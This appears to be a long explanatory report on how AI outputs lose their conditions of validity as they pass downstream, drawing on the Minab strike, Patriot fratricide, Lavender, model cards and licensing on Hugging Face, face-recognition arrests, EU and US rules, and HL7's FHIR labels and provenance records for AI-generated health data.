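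The US had made a similar mistake without modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

AI has a larger part in Bloomberg's later account, though not the main one. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes that account as a series of failures, including old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

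David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, because the Pentagon had not published its findings. Cooper had said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Bloomberg's report is consistent with both statements, because it does not describe Maven ordering or carrying out the attack.

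A human decision adds little protection if the person relies on the same record as the software. Suppose Maven proposes a building as a target because the database lists it as a military facility, and an officer confirms this by looking it up in the same database. The target appears to have passed two checks, but both depend on one old entry. Only a source outside the database, such as a recent photograph or the school's website, could expose the error.

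AI can also make review harder by supplying more targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a more limited role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. If checking one target took an analyst an hour, 25 analysts would need a 40-hour week to check 1,000, which would be possible during weeks of planning but not on the morning of an attack.

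The available evidence suggests that weak review explains the strike better than bad data or context stripping. The error began with a wrong record, but any database that goes back decades will contain some, which is why officers are supposed to recheck old records. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the initial imagery and intelligence on a target are "just the start". If CNN's sources are right, the caveat about age did reach senior commanders, who went ahead anyway.

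Context stripping explains why the 2019 note was lost. The note stayed in one tool while the label it contradicted went on to the planners. Context stripping would explain more if the staff who worked from Maven's list could not see the age alerts, but it is not publicly clear whether they could.

### Using AI to check old intelligence

After the strike, the US military expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures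 for rechecking targets before a strike.

Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. At Minab, even a simple comparison might have revealed the school.

Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence database. If it flags a building as a probable school, an analyst can remove that building from today's list, but the label stays in the database until someone changes it. Another program could reuse the wrong label, much as the planners did after the 2019 note. Adding alerts will also achieve little if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones.

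There is little public evidence that AI has made US strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Those experiments do not test the 2026 changes, which have a different purpose.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air-defense system tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2 they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

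In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. Its criteria for identifying such missiles, which included speed and flight path, were broad enough to cover many types from around the world. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

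The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its equipment was faulty. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defense. The symbol on their screen did not show how loosely the software defined an anti-radiation missile. The board found that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or recognizing false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they knew little about other air traffic in the area.

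A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's wider performance in a 2005 report. The system operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 allied flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem from the hospital example. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, almost half the number of real attacks. Some 60 Patriot units were deployed, and several could track the same flight, so each aircraft had more than one chance of being misclassified.

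John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, made a related criticism in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking, but the crews' training did not cover this.

Context stripping therefore explains most of the Tornado's loss. The software's classifications reached the crew without the known warnings about errors, and a system designed for heavy missile attacks was used around many friendly aircraft. The missing identification signal was bad data, and it removed a safeguard that might have saved the jet. Review was also weak, but a crew that believes a missile is coming has good reason not to spend longer checking. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The cause of the F/A-18's loss is less certain because there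 is less public evidence.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His main sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war.

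According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists for targeting. Officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each rating. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

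At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, the list would contain about 3,700 people with no such affiliation. Checking that someone is male would find few of these errors, because a man with no connection to Hamas would pass.

A random sample of several hundred can estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. But the 90% figure applies only to the list that staff sampled, and Abraham's sources said that the threshold for counting someone as a militant kept changing. Suppose 90% of the 10,000 people with the highest ratings are correctly identified as militants, and the army then lowers the threshold to add another 10,000, of whom only 60% are correctly identified. The full list would be 75% correct, but officers might still quote 90%.

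The sample also reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which does not establish that someone is a lawful target. One source objected that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Others said the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defense workers or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

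The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

If Abraham's sources are right, weak review explains most of the risk to wrongly marked people. Officers reportedly knew about the 10% error rate but used the lists anyway, and their check could not find most of the errors. Context stripping would have added to the risk if officers applied the 90% figure to lists with a lower threshold. Bad training data could also have contributed, but no one can estimate its effect from the published accounts. If the military's description is accurate, independently examining each target would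 have caught at least some of the mistakes.

### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon's review of the Minab strike was still unpublished in late October. Cohen reported that the investigating officer had submitted a version in April, but that Central Command held on to it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

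Secrecy can also prevent people inside the military from learning what went wrong. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted interview findings to a handful of officers, although other commanders could have used them to avoid mistakes in later strikes. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official disagreed, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

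For now, most of the detailed evidence about the decisions before the strike comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to blame another part of the chain. An intelligence analyst might emphasize that commanders ignored warnings, while a commander might emphasize the old database. The outdated record is fairly well established, because several news organizations describe it. Maven's influence on the decision is less certain, because the strongest claims about it come from people describing an investigation that outsiders can't read.

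Outsiders also can't calculate how often the targeting process fails. The US had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to the Washington Post, but the military has not published how many of them were based on old records or how many wrong entries its reviewers caught in time. Without those numbers, it is unclear whether Minab was a rare failure of review or whether other old records also went through unchecked.

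## Model cards and intended-use statements

A model card sets out a model's conditions of use, but it may not reach the people who need it, because it stays with the model while other systems receive only the outputs. The 2019 note about the Minab school also failed to reach the people who needed it.

### What a card can record

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format. A card should be one or two pages long, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" means anything that might change how well the model works, such as people's skin type, the camera or the lighting. Developers should report results separately for each important factor, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

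One of the sample cards is for a program that scores online comments by how toxic readers are likely to find them. Its developers intended it to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. The card also compares the program's first version, which performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with its fifth, which did much better. A reader therefore needs to know which version produced a score before relying on either set of results.

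A card has room for most of the validity conditions in the sepsis example, though some fit better than others:

| Validity condition | Where a card can record it | What a reuser still needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Model details | Which version produced this score |
| Population | Intended use, factors, evaluation data | Whether the new cases are similar |
| Quantity predicted | Intended use or training data | Whether the new use needs the same quantity |
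| Threshold | Metrics | Which threshold this site uses |
| Human review | Intended use, if the developer mentions it | Whether anyone reviewed this output |
| Date | Model details | When someone last tested the model |

The format has no separate prompt for human review or for what the model predicts. The toxicity card defines "toxic" under training data, and the definition covers rude or unreasonable comments that are "likely to make you leave a discussion". Someone who skipped that section might assume that a high score meant hatred or threats. The date prompt is for when the team developed the model, which may be long before or after the latest test.

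### Scores without a card

Suppose a news site stores a toxicity score with every comment. A year later, another team averages the scores for each commenter and bans the people with the highest averages. The model card rules out using the scores to judge specific individuals, but the second team found only a column of numbers called "toxicity" and had no reason to think that a document about it existed.

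According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people a model card should help include software developers who use the model's predictions. But the format does not link a prediction to the model's card. The second team would have to learn that a model produced the column, identify the model and its version, and find the right card.

A card also describes a model in general, but whether the model's outputs are valid can depend on where it runs. The right alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model, for example, differs between hospitals. Epic could publish its recommended starting threshold on a card, but each hospital would have to add the threshold it uses and whether a nurse reads the alerts, because Epic could not keep track of that for every hospital.

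Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and that standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near future. They recommended using cards together with outside audits and other checks.

### Shorter cards on adapted models

Developers often take someone else's model, fine-tune it (train it further for a narrower task), and publish the result as a new model. Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and traced which ones were built from which others.

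About 67% of the models had a card. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Almost every model with a known parent or child had a card, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters.

The children's cards were also more likely to come from a template. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues think this text comes from software packages for adapting models. Hugging Face's own training software, for example, writes a draft card for the developer to complete, with "More information needed" under intended uses. If the developer publishes the draft unchanged, the card has no information about intended use.

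Length is a crude measure of what a card contains. A fine-tuned model's card can be short because it links to the parent model's card, and copying the parent's test results could be misleading, since fine-tuning may have changed the model's performance. The fine-tuned model needs new tests and a new statement of its conditions. Laufer and colleagues did not check how many short cards left these out, so their results show that documentation shrinks, but not how often an important condition disappears. A warning can also be kept but weakened, as Whisper's was in Microsoft's catalog.

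### Licenses that change or go missing

Some developers put restrictions on use in the model's license, which has more legal force than a card. Licenses also change between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licenses differed in 14.98% of them. The changes were mostly from commercial or restrictive licenses to more permissive ones.

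Google's Gemma license, for example, restricts certain uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on the model or an adapted version to include the agreement. Models derived from Gemma that have a different license most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how a model is used. A developer who reads only the derived model's license would not know about Gemma's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness is stronger than their fear of legal action. They compared license labels and did not review each case, so they can't say how many of the license changes broke the original model's terms.

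Even permissive licenses have conditions. MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a work, provided they keep the license text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether people do. They traced 124,278 chains in which a dataset on Hugging Face trained a model and an application on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used that model. In 28,724 of these chains, all three parts had a permissive label. The researchers searched the files of each part for the documents that the license requires:

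| Part of the chain | Number checked | Had both license text and copyright notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

Most of the models (95.8%) had a license label such as "MIT" but no license text. Even when a dataset or model had complete documents, developers who reused it usually dropped them. Only 27.59% of models kept the notice from such a dataset, and only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from such a model.

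The last figure probably overstates the number of legal breaches. Many applications contain only code that downloads the model when they run, and a developer could argue that this does not distribute a copy. The figure also rests on only about 130 models (3.2% of 4,077). A missing notice doesn't make a model less accurate, but the audit is relevant to context stripping because a license notice is about the easiest condition to pass on. Developers only have to copy a short text that never changes. A statement about which patients a model suits takes more care to pass on, so developers probably pass it on no more often.

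### What producers write and reusers look for

Reusers can miss existing information because they look in the wrong place. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications on GitHub. They asked both groups where 20 kinds of information belong, and the groups' answers differed significantly for 16. For training settings, 67.5% of producers chose the README, a general description file, while 42.0% of reusers expected a configuration file.

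Part of this mismatch may come from terminology, because the model card on Hugging Face is the README file. For test results, 65.0% of producers chose the README and 37.7% of reusers chose the model card, so some of them may have meant the same page.

Producers also admitted to gaps in their documentation, and only 22% said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure was often or always the reason, while about 13% said the same of worries about helping competitors. This is encouraging in one respect, because a lack of time is easier to fix than an unwillingness to share information.

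When documentation is missing, reusers search other sites, run their own tests or choose another model. Only 31.4% of reusers and 27.9% of producers had traced a model back beyond its immediate parent. Someone using a model three adaptations later may therefore not find a condition in the original card, even though the card is public.

The survey is small, and only about 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited reusers took part. People who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates of complete documentation could be lower.

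### Whether open-weight models need more than cards

Many models on Hugging Face are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't see how people then use them or switch off a model that someone misuses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that model cards cannot control this use, even when the cards are well written.

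A study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026 found that all but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. But only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, a list of what users may not do with the model. The more popular models in the sample were no better documented than the rest. Safety sections often contained general disclaimers, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing any test or the conditions under which safeguards fail.

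Chae and colleagues mainly argue that model cards, use policies and licenses differ in how well they can restrict users. A card only gives information. A use policy forbids some uses, but users may never have agreed to it, especially if it is on a separate website. A license is more likely to bind them, but 61.4% of the models had permissive licenses, which grant broad rights and leave no room for restrictions on use. Alibaba, for instance, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it has released most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their cards.

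One proposal would change model cards, use policies and licenses. A model's card would describe which earlier models influenced it and how it behaved in realistic misuse tests. Developers would adopt standard use policies, which new licenses would include. The licenses would also cover a model's outputs, including whether someone may train another model on them.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that mandatory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, but argue that model cards are for technically skilled readers. The survey by Ajibode and colleagues gives this argument some support. When choosing a model, 37.5% of reusers considered documentation critical, second only to the model's size at 40.3%.

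New licenses would not solve the problem of lost conditions, because developers already replace restrictive licenses with permissive ones and omit notices that take seconds to copy. Chae and colleagues themselves doubt that copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, any license based on copyright would be weaker. Enforcing the model cards that already exist might be more useful. Reusers in the survey chose a mandatory card template as one of the most helpful changes, and one respondent pointed out that Hugging Face already has a format it could require.

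Chae and colleagues are right that a card cannot bind anyone, but the reply is more convincing on what to do first. Hugging Face could refuse to publish a model whose intended-use section is empty, without waiting for a court to decide whether a license is valid. It would find it harder to judge whether the section is accurate. Neither a required card nor a license would do much for someone who finds a score in a database, because that person has not downloaded the model, seen its card or agreed to its license.

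### Face-recognition matches marked as leads

One possible solution to this problem is to put the warning on the output itself, as US police forces have done with face recognition. These systems compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and list the people who look most similar. Many departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them.

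In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry image from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which matched it to an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams. The report sent to Detroit detectives stated in capital letters that the match was "not a positive identification" and was not probable cause for arrest.

A detective then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case.

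The lineup mostly repeated the software's comparison, though it looked like the extra evidence that the warning called for. Suppose police search ten million photos with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. They should expect about ten false matches. If the thief is in the database too, each of the 11 people matched has about a 9% chance of being the thief, before any other evidence. All of them look like the person in the video, because the software chose them for that resemblance. A witness who knows the thief only from that video is likely to pick any one of them from a lineup of strangers. Evidence about where Williams was at the time would have been a real check.

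The Washington Post reported similar cases in January 2025. Of the 23 police departments it examined, 15 had arrested people identified by software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those departments had policies requiring officers to corroborate a match. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post could study only departments that kept and released detailed records, so its count is not a national estimate. The count also does not show how often officers follow the rule.

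In the Williams case, unlike in ordinary context stripping, the warning reached the person who needed it, but nothing stopped the detective from going ahead. Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. The detective had relied on such a lineup, and the old warning did not mention lineups.

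### When a new purpose brings legal duties

A system's intended use can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, has the heaviest duties, such as testing the system and managing its risks. These duties are strictest for high-risk uses, which include recruitment and deciding who gets credit.

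Suppose a company sells a chatbot for drafting emails, and an employer starts using it to rank job applicants. The new purpose makes the system high-risk, so under Article 25 of the Act, the employer counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This is much stricter than the guidance for US banks, which only advises further analysis when a model's use changes.

The original company must cooperate and supply the information that the new provider needs, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion in the documentation can therefore have legal effect. The rule also gives developers a reason to exclude every high-risk use, even uses their system might suit, since writing a broad exclusion takes less work than helping each reuser.

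Article 25 applies more clearly to a reused system than to a reused output. If a hospital's bed-planning program reads sepsis flags from a table, the sepsis software keeps running for its original purpose. A regulator might decide that the hospital has changed the software's purpose, or that the planning program is a separate system with its own provider. The planning program's team would also have to realize that it was using another system's output in a new way, and teams that use an output without telling its owner often don't.

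These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

According to Chae and colleagues, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to give information and documentation to companies that plan to build the models into their own systems since August 2, 2025. Developers can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, whose documentation form is much like a model card and covers intended use and restrictions.

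Models with a free and open-source license are generally exempt, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The exemption could cover many of the popular open-weight models, since many have permissive licenses. The duty also doesn't cover the team that reused the toxicity scores in the news-site example, because it protects companies that integrate the model, and the team had integrated only a column of its output.

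### Source information in US health records

The United States came closer to putting a model card next to each score. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to National Law Review.

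Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated and monitors it. They also include uses outside the tool's scope, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The software can show the information on screen, behind a click or through a link.

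A doctor looking at a sepsis score could therefore reach the conditions behind it in a few clicks. This does not help a program that reads the score from a database, but a hospital employee building one could at least look the conditions up.

The requirement is about to end. ONC proposed removing it as part of a plan to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, issued on October 26, 2026, removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the source attributes, along with a requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

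ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department expects all the changes together to save $1.55 billion, but that total doesn't show what the cards cost.

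Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Some commenters said that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, not doctors at the bedside. ONC's evidence about clinicians doesn't cover those readers. A purchasing committee might read a card once and then reject the tool or restrict its use, which would affect every patient even if no doctor opened the card. It is unclear how often committees did this, and the requirement will have lasted only about two years.

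The FDA will not fill the whole gap, because many prediction tools in health records fall outside its review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Hospitals that get the information will have to pass it on to their staff, since the engineer who builds a bed-planning program is unlikely to read the contract for the sepsis software.

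## Provenance records that travel with an output

Instead of relying on people to find a model card or a contract, developers can attach a provenance record to each output.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records, called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a lab result.
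- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or running software.

For example, a laboratory measures a patient's blood potassium at 5.9 mmol/L, above the usual range of about 3.5 to 5. An AI model reads this result along with the patient's medication and allergy lists. It writes "High, probably caused by lisinopril", a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. A doctor then checks the interpretation and approves it. In PROV's notation, the main facts look like this:

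```
used(model run, potassium result)
used(model run, medication list)
used(model run, allergy list)
wasGeneratedBy(interpretation, model run)
wasDerivedFrom(interpretation, potassium result)
wasDerivedFrom(interpretation, medication list)
wasAssociatedWith(model run, model version 3.1)
actedOnBehalfOf(model version 3.1, hospital)
used(review, interpretation)
wasAssociatedWith(review, doctor)
```

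The model read the allergy list, but the interpretation does not derive from it, because the list had no effect on what the model wrote. Moreau and Missier compare this to a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. They don't specify how to decide whether one thing derives from another, and this is hard to tell with a language model.

In PROV, an entity has fixed aspects, so an edited interpretation is a new entity derived from the old one. If someone later changes "probably" to "certainly", the record will show that the doctor approved only the earlier wording. PROV can also describe where a provenance record came from, which is useful because the record, like a model card, is only as reliable as its author.

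### A mandatory label and an optional record

Hospitals need an agreed place to put these details. HL7, an organization that develops standards for health data, maintains a widely used format called FHIR, which stores data as separate records, such as one for each lab result. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking the records that AI has produced or changed. It requires a short label, AIAST, which stands for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Everything else is optional, as HL7 sets out in its list of requirements:

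| Information | Required? | In the potassium example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label on the whole record | Yes | AI had some part in this record |
| Label on individual elements | No | AI wrote the interpretation, not the 5.9 |
| Model and version | No | Version 3.1 |
| Model card | No | A link to the card for version 3.1 |
| Inputs | No | The potassium result and the two lists |
| Prompt | No | The hospital's instructions to the model |
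| Human reviewer | No | The doctor who approved the interpretation |

With only the mandatory label, a shortened version of the lab record would look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      { "code": "AIAST",
        "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted" }
    ]
  },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L" },
  "interpretation": [
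    { "text": "High, probably caused by lisinopril" }
  ]
}
```

The label is always in the same place, so a program can find it in any kind of record. But this record doesn't show that a laboratory instrument measured the 5.9 and that AI wrote only the interpretation. A second label on the interpretation would make that clear. HL7 gives the example of a diagnostic report whose conclusion came from AI. If the conclusion has its own label, a program that excludes AI content can drop it and still use the rest of the report.

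The label also doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether anyone checked its work. The record would look the same whether a doctor wrote the interpretation and AI corrected one word, or AI wrote all of it and nobody read it. An earlier HL7 draft included codes for adding context to a label, but HL7 later removed them as experimental. The reviewer's name therefore belongs in the optional provenance record.

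A missing provenance record doesn't show that AI wasn't used, since the guide doesn't require one. A missing label is better evidence, but only if the software follows the guide. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by the system that produces the data, and puts detecting undeclared AI outside the guide's scope. If a doctor pastes a chatbot's answer into a note, the record software may have no data showing that the text came from AI.

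HL7 did not make the label mandatory until 2026. The earlier draft left it optional because labels might "have adverse effects" in some uses. Developers could have relied on the provenance record alone, but without the label, every downstream program would have had to search for a record behind each piece of data. According to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), an account of an August meeting, almost everyone who commented on the question wanted the label to be mandatory.

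The guide's formal status is less settled. HL7 had put a draft to a ballot but had not published an official version, and in August its team was still working through the ballot comments. The working copy is now labeled version 1.0.0 with trial-use status, but its front page still contains the placeholder "Plain Language Summary goes here". HL7 calls this copy a continuous build, not an authorized publication. A hospital that requires the guide in a contract should name a specific version.

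### Finding a faulty model's output

A provenance record can also help after something goes wrong. If a hospital discovers that version 3.1 identifies lisinopril as the cause too often, it can search for every record that lists this version and have people review them. It can do the same for a faulty prompt or source document. HL7 notes that such a search finds records worth checking but doesn't show that they are wrong. With only the label, the hospital would have to look through the output of every AI system it has ever used.

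This is a good argument for making the full record mandatory, at least for AI output that affects treatment. HL7 made it optional partly to keep records small and avoid extra lookups. Adding provenance records may not take much work, though. Malte Sussdorff, who develops software for German medical practices, told the August meeting that it took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. About ten doctors in two practices were using the result. A large hospital with dozens of suppliers would probably find it harder.

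A more serious gap is that HL7's guide does not explain how to record several AI models that work one after another, although it suggests some possibilities. A participant in the August meeting described a phone call in which one AI transcribes the speech, another extracts the facts and a third fills in a questionnaire. Each step needs its own provenance record. Sussdorff's team already saves the transcript separately, with its own record, before passing it on, so a reviewer can tell whether an error came from the transcription or a later step. If the team saved only the finished questionnaire, its record could omit the transcription model.

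HL7 also describes a case where AI prepares a temporary analysis for a doctor's appointment. The hospital keeps only the final report, which the doctor writes with AI assistance. The report's provenance record lists the information the AI judged relevant, while a separate audit trail can show everything it searched. This keeps the record short, but a reviewer who suspects the AI ignored an important result will also need the audit trail.

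### How labels should spread

HL7 requires a label on any record that AI has influenced. Its guide is less clear about whether a doctor who reads a labeled interpretation and then writes a separate note must label that note too. The safest rule would give every result the labels of all its inputs. This would preserve every declared AI influence, but almost everything would soon have the label.

Suppose AI had a part in 5% of a hospital's records, spread at random. A summary that draws on 20 records would inherit an AI label 64.2% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.642. A report that combines five such summaries, each drawn from different records, would inherit one 99.4% of the time. Doctors would learn to ignore the label, and a developer who wanted data free of AI influence would have to discard nearly all the reports.

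Computer security researchers call this problem label creep. They found it in programs that mark secret or untrusted data and pass the mark on to anything calculated from that data. HL7's definition of AI could make label creep worse because it includes any computer-based logic that might affect confidence in the data, which could cover an ordinary risk formula as well as a language model.

A hospital could slow the spread of labels by passing on only those from inputs that a result derives from. The allergy list in the potassium example would then not add a label to the result, even if AI had written it. This works well for a program that adds up numbers, because its developer knows which numbers went into the total. With a language model, it is hard to tell which of 20 documents shaped a sentence. Asking the model to list its sources would help only if the list were accurate.

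A better approach is probably to label what AI did at each step and link to the inputs' own records. A doctor's note based on the potassium interpretation would have no AI label, but it would link to the labeled interpretation. Someone who needed data with no AI influence could check the links, and another doctor reading the note would not see a warning about every distant input. HL7's rule applies to any AI influence, so it may require a label on the note anyway. A hospital would have to settle whether it does before relying on links alone.

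Users also differ in how much AI-influenced data they can accept. HL7 expects that little will be acceptable for recommending medication or training another model, and more for studying a whole population. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* showed why developers need to find records that people wrote. *Healthcare AI* (2024), a blog post about the work of HL7's security group, suggests that an AI could ignore anything an earlier AI wrote. But excluding every record labeled as AI-influenced can also distort the data. If busy clinics use AI scribes most, the remaining training set will include too few of their patients.

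### Removing a label after review

A hospital could also limit labels by removing them once a person approves the content. The doctor who approved the potassium interpretation has taken responsibility for it, and a permanent AI label might make other doctors doubt work that a colleague has checked. Security researchers call a similar step endorsement, in which someone with the right authority declares that untrusted data can now be trusted.

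Approval can mean very little, as with the hurried doctor who signed the note about the sore knee. Removing the AI label also makes the remaining errors harder to find. If 30 of 1,000 AI interpretations are wrong and reviewers catch 20, the other 10 will look like human work, and a later search for AI-labeled records will miss them.

HL7 keeps the AIAST label after review and adds the reviewer to the provenance record. In one of its examples, AI drafts a health plan's decision on whether to approve a treatment, and a person verifies the decision before release. The released decision still has the label. Keeping it is the better default because authorship and review are separate facts. A developer choosing training data needs to know that a model wrote the text even if doctors approved it.

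There should be a way to correct a wrong label. A hospital might also remove a label when a person has redone the work from the original sources. In the potassium example, the doctor would have to interpret the result from the patient's chart without starting from the AI's answer. Only reading the AI's answer and clicking "approve" would not be enough. The hospital should keep the old version and record who removed the label, when and why. If AI later edits the text, the label should return.

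### How records are lost

Even a complete provenance record can fail to reach another system. In FHIR, it is usually a separate record that points to the lab result, so a program that requests only the result gets the result's label but not the details in the provenance record. The program can request both together, or the hospital can embed the provenance inside the result, but someone has to plan for either solution.

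Format conversion causes further losses. HL7's guide does not yet support two older HL7 formats that hospitals may still use, although *Healthcare AI* points out that both have places for the AIAST code. An engineer who exports lab results to a spreadsheet may keep columns for the patient, the value and the interpretation, and drop the rest. Conversion can also introduce AI. HL7 describes software that uses AI to turn a PDF of lab results into structured records. The measurements came from a laboratory, but every new record needs a label because the AI could have misread the PDF.

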